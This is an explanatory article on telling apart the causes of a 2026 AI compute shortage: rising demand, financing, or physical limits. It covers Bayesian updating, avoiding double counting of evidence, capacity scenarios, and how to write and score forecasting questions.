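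Usage limits on chatbots show that compute is scarce, but not that customers would pay more for it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that limits appear mostly on monthly plans, because someone who uses ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same fee. Token counts are therefore good evidence of demand only when customers pay per token.

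The other correction is for efficiency. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while the raw computing power of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. Token use could therefore grow about 1.8 times as much as raw computing power did without straining supply further.

Utilisation ranks low partly because a rented chip may be idle. AI laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Data centres that are fully rented in spring may therefore reflect the demand that laboratories expected the previous autumn.

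### Why rents and waitlists settle so little

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one cause over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first cause is at work, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

Suppose a forecaster thinks old-chip rents would rise sharply in 80% of demand-led shortages and 60% of financing-led ones. A sharp rise is then about 1.3 times as likely in a demand-led shortage. If waitlists grow in 95% of demand-led shortages and 90% of financing-led ones, the ratio is below 1.1. These percentages are guesses, but any reasonable guesses will give ratios near 1, because every kind of shortage produces high rents and long queues. Rents are much more useful for telling a shortage from a glut.

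A very large rise in rents is less useful than it seems for telling rising demand from retreating capital. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could go much higher before users cut back. If that is right, the demand elasticity is very low. With an elasticity of 0.1 and a fixed number of chips, a supply shortfall of only 4% raises rents by about half. A small problem with loans, memory or power can then raise rents as much as a surge in demand.

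### Pairs of indicators

Loan terms and lead times are the best pair of indicators to read together. If lenders turn away enough buyers to reduce total orders, lead times get shorter. If lead times stay long while weak borrowers lose their loans, other buyers are taking the chips, and credit is affecting who owns them more than how many are made.

The next example includes all three causes, and all its figures are illustrative. Updating means multiplying each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that cause is the true one, then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

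| | Demand | Financing | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that the loan gap widens | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Probability after the gap widens | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| Chance that lead times lengthen | 60% | 15% | 70% |
| Probability if lead times lengthen | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Probability if they shorten instead | 19% | 64% | 17% |

The credit news, including loan terms, puts the chance of a financing-led shortage at 42%. That estimate then falls to 14% or rises to 64%, depending on lead times.

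Lead times can also shorten because buyers have nowhere to plug in new servers, so the next thing to check is how many powered sites have no chips. If there are many, buyers probably lack money. Lead times for Nvidia's chips could also shorten because buyers switched suppliers, even while total demand kept growing. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments in a single quarter, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

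Paid token use and payback time help distinguish strong demand from a shortage of chips. Either can leave payback time unchanged, because chip prices rise along with rents. But only strong demand should push paid token use, corrected for efficiency, above its earlier trend.

### Working through the odds

With only two causes, odds are quicker than percentages. The rule is

- **new odds** = old odds × likelihood ratio

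and odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a forecaster starts with 60:40 odds that a shortage is demand-led rather than financing-led. Lenders then cut advance rates, which the forecaster expects in 10% of demand-led shortages and 40% of financing-led ones, a ratio of 1:4. Providers also report that every chip is rented, which the forecaster expects in 90% of demand-led shortages and 75% of financing-led ones, a ratio of 1.2:1.

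| Evidence | Multiply odds by | Odds for demand | Probability of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.50 | 60% |
| Lenders cut advance rates | 1/4 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Every chip has a renter | 1.2 | 0.45 | 31% |

Nearly all the change comes from the credit news, so its ratio needs the most thought. If the forecaster had used 1:2, the final probability of demand would be 47%. Anyone who can't choose between 1:2 and 1:4 should report a range or a figure near 40%.

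Estimating the two percentages separately helps to avoid a biased ratio. People who read that lenders are cutting advance rates tend to consider only how well the news fits a credit squeeze, but the ratio also depends on how often lenders would cut them while demand was booming. In 2026 some banks reached their limits on AI lending because they had financed so much of the boom, so that percentage is not close to zero.

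### Counting one event twice

Suppose a second story about cautious lenders appears. Multiplying the odds by 1/4 again would lower them to 0.11 and the probability of demand to 10%. That is right only if the second story describes a separate event that was equally likely with or without the first. If both stories describe the same loans, the probability should stay at 31%.

This mistake was easy to make by early November 2026. In late October, *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), from the little-known markets site Second Order by TKN, reported that Nebius had taken a 364-day bridge loan from Citigroup while the high-yield market waited for the midterm elections. On 9 November, Reuters mentioned Nebius's $3.5 billion Citigroup loan, which is almost certainly the same one. The site's report adds the loan's term, which means that Nebius has to refinance in about a year.

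Often it isn't clear whether two stories overlap. The likelihood ratio for the newer story should then allow for what the forecaster already knows. Suppose there is a 70% chance that another outlet would repeat the original news whatever the cause. Otherwise a new story appears only if there has been a new cut, with the same 10% and 40% chances as before. The chance of seeing the new story is then

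- **if demand is the cause:** 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73
- **if financing is the cause:** 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82

The ratio is 0.89, and the probability of demand moves from 31% to 29%.

Different indicators can also share a cause. On one Thursday in early November, falling share prices cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, by $2.5 trillion. Such a fall can weaken neocloud shares, bond prices and bankers' confidence within days, so it is safer to treat these as one piece of evidence with one ratio. Lead times and advance rates on new loans respond more slowly, so they add more information.

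The starting odds can also lead to double counting. A forecaster who settled on 60:40 in late November had already read about wary banks and should not count that evidence again. Recording the starting odds with their date and listing all later evidence prevents most of these errors.

### How fast compute grows without a surprise

Adjusting a forecast for the cause of a shortage requires a baseline growth rate, and published rates differ. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Signs of further slowing aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by July 2026.

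Epoch AI estimated in an older analysis that the total stock of computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. After two years, the stock would be 10.9 times as large if it grew 3.3-fold a year and 6.3 times as large if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

The lower rate is the better baseline for the next two years, because future growth depends on the chips that factories are adding now, while the 3.3 figure includes the surge of 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock slows from threefold in 2025 to about 2.6-fold in 2027. The two published rates differ by more than the effect of any shortage below, so a forecaster should settle the baseline before diagnosing the cause of a shortage.

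### From diagnosis to capacity

The next table sets the world's stock of AI computing power at 100 for December 2026. In the baseline, the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and the departures from it are illustrative.

| Case | One quarter | Four quarters | Eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 126 | 250 | 625 |
| Demand-led: high rents attract 10% more chips in the second year | 126 | 250 | 660 |
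| Financing-led: owners other than the five largest hyperscalers cancel half their second-year additions | 126 | 250 | 570 |
| Financing-led, severe: hyperscalers also cut theirs by a quarter | 126 | 250 | 505 |
| Physical limit: additions only double each year | 124 | 229 | 485 |

The cases barely differ after one quarter because most chips that will be running in March 2027 are already in a building or on their way to one. Buyers have also ordered, and often partly paid for, much of what will arrive during the rest of 2027. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, so decisions made in early 2027 will determine much of what is running at the end of 2028.

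The financing cases are mild because most AI compute belongs to companies that do not depend on neocloud lenders. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If all other owners cancelled half of their additions, total additions would fall by only about 15%. The fall might be smaller, since cash-rich companies could buy some of the chips that others gave up.

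Hyperscalers now depend partly on lenders, though. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected these five companies' combined capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that they have to draw on savings or raise money, so the severe case deserves a probability of at least a few percent. Even in that case, the world would have five times as much computing power in two years.

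Observers disagree about how much financing matters. In May 2026 The Information introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda by calling capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. In August, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) used Anthropic's build-out to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. Both can be right, because the panelists' companies borrow to build, while Hutcheson studied a lab that others were eager to build for. But the paper came out before banks became wary in November of deals that Anthropic itself had guaranteed, so its argument deserves somewhat less weight now.

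### What happens to rents and training

| | One quarter | Four quarters | Eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-led: rents on existing chips | High, perhaps rising | Easing as ordered chips arrive | Well below today's |
| Demand-led: compute for training | Customers compete for it | Catching up | Above baseline |
| Financing-led: rents on existing chips | Flat, or falling if renters lose funding | Rising | High until lenders return and new sites open |
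| Financing-led: compute for training | Little change at the largest laboratories | Smaller laboratories fall behind | Below baseline, sharply if investors leave the laboratories too |
| Physical limit: rents on existing chips | High | High | Easing only if factories or grids have expanded |
| Physical limit: compute for training | Near baseline | Slightly below | Below, least for laboratories with early contracts |

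The table gives the most likely direction, and its forecast for rents in a demand-led shortage is the least certain. In July 2026 the analyst Benedict Evans called the crunch transitory in *Ways to think about token pricing*, with at least a trillion dollars of data-centre spending on the way. In May, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) had found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If that trend continues, rents would stay high even with new chips arriving on schedule. Evans adds that the crunch came mostly from software development. Future demand is therefore hard to predict, since other uses might follow or programmers' demand might level off.

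Compute for training grows at a different rate from total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the baseline for new capacity. The leading laboratories have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year.

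If a laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, its share of that stock grows 1.6-fold a year. A laboratory that started with 10% would have 16% after one year and 26% after two. It can keep this up for a while by outbidding smaller companies, but not for many years. Anyone who extrapolates fivefold growth to the end of 2028 therefore needs a reason to think that the laboratories can still increase their share.

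Laboratories also have to divide their chips between training new models and serving customers. For example, a laboratory with 100 units of compute might use 60 for research and training and 40 for customers.

- **Demand-led shortage.** Its total grows fourfold to 400, but customers need six times as much as before, or 240. That leaves 160 for research and training, 2.7 times the old amount.
- **Investors withdraw from the laboratory.** Its total only doubles to 200. Customers need three times as much, or 120, which leaves 80, or 1.3 times the old amount.

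Serving customers brings in money immediately, unlike training, so a laboratory short of cash has good reason to cut training first. Training would therefore slow far more if investors in AI laboratories pulled back than if lenders to neoclouds did.

The largest training runs are also fairly well protected from trouble at neoclouds. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX sites among the record holders. All four can raise money more easily than a neocloud. Public opposition or a missing grid connection is a bigger threat to such sites than a higher credit spread.

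### Combining the cases

A forecaster who isn't sure of the diagnosis should answer each question once per cause and then average the answers, weighted by how likely each cause is. Suppose the question is whether the world's stock of AI compute will grow at least 5.5-fold in eight quarters. The forecaster's answers, again illustrative, are 75% if demand is the cause, 40% if financing is and 30% if a physical limit is. With the probabilities given earlier for the summer and autumn of 2026 (60%, 15% and 25%), the result is

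- 0.60 × 75% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.25 × 30% = 59%

If bad credit news moved the weights to 30%, 45% and 25%, the forecast would drop by only 11 points, to 48%, even though the probability of a financing-led shortage would have tripled. Forecasts of rents for small customers, or of whether neoclouds can borrow, would change more.

Uncertainty should also grow quickly with the forecast horizon. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that small changes in monthly or weekly growth compound, and that one to two years ahead "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide". Demand that grows 12% a month instead of 10% is 6% higher after one quarter, 24% after four and 54% after eight. A forecaster can be fairly precise about March 2027 but should give a range of at least a factor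 of two for demand at the end of 2028.

### Questions that resolve clearly

Analysts can usefully ask whether demand caused the shortage, but it is a bad question for a forecasting contest because nobody will ever be able to settle it with a published figure. "Will GPU rents fall in 2027?" is little better for a contest, because indexes give different rents for the same chip, and the rents of two chips can move in opposite directions in the same week.

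A good forecasting question specifies the quantity, the publisher, the period, the threshold, and how the question will be resolved if the publisher stops reporting or changes its method. The questions below specify all but the last, and their answers would help to distinguish rising demand from retreating capital.

| Question | Resolves on | A yes is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Will Ornn's H200 index average more than $6.50 in December 2027? | Mean of the daily values for the month | Money or hardware stayed short |
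| Will Nebius raise at least $1 billion of debt with a term of three years or more between January and September 2027? | Company announcements and filings | Lenders came back |
| Will CoreWeave's active power more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027? | Its annual reports for the two years | Lenders and grids kept up with demand |
| Will AI chips sold in 2028 have at least 2.5 times the computing power of those sold in 2027? | Epoch AI's first estimate published after 1 April 2029 | No physical limit held back production |

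The rent question uses a monthly average because weekly readings are noisy. Its threshold is close to the late-November price, where the diagnoses lead to different forecasts. With a threshold of $1 or $50, almost everyone would give the same answer, so the result would be uninformative. If Ornn publishes fewer than 20 daily values in the month, the question could resolve on a named rival index, adjusted by the average gap between the two indexes over the previous three months.

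The chip question specifies which estimate counts because Epoch AI revises its figures, which have wide margins of error. Its central estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024, for example, was about 791,000 chips, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000. A change of method may therefore decide a result close to the threshold, so forecasters should avoid probabilities near 0% or 100% even when they are sure about the number of chips.

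Sometimes the event being forecast needs a definition. "Will lenders pull back from AI?" could become "Will CoreWeave announce a chip-backed loan of at least $1 billion, without a guarantee from another company, in the first half of 2027?" The narrower question misses some of what the forecaster cares about, but three or four like it cover more.

### Scoring

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 59% scores 0.17 if the answer is yes and 0.35 if it is no, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

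Double counting evidence worsens a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who counts one credit story twice might answer 10% on a question where the evidence supports 31%. If such questions resolve yes 31% of the time, the 10% answers will average 0.258 and the 31% answers 0.214. The double counter does slightly worse than someone who answers 50% without reading any news, which scores 0.25.

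Numerical forecasts need a range. The interval score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025.

Suppose one forecaster had put an 80% range of 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold around that figure, and another had put an 80% range of 1.6-fold to 3.2-fold. Measured in logs, the narrow range scores 0.35 for its width and 1.05 for missing the outcome, for a total of 1.40. The wide range contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 0.69.

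Forecast scores mean little without a baseline. One simple baseline is to assume that H200 rents will equal last month's average and that additions will grow 2.5-fold a year. If weighing ten indicators doesn't beat this baseline over a year or two, the forecaster should simplify the method.

Questions that depend on the same event also provide less evidence of skill than the same number of independent questions. If Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda all borrow in early 2027 because the elections are over and banks have new annual budgets, predicting all three should count as one correct forecast. Spreading questions across rents, loans, power and chip production, with several closing dates, gives a fairer test.
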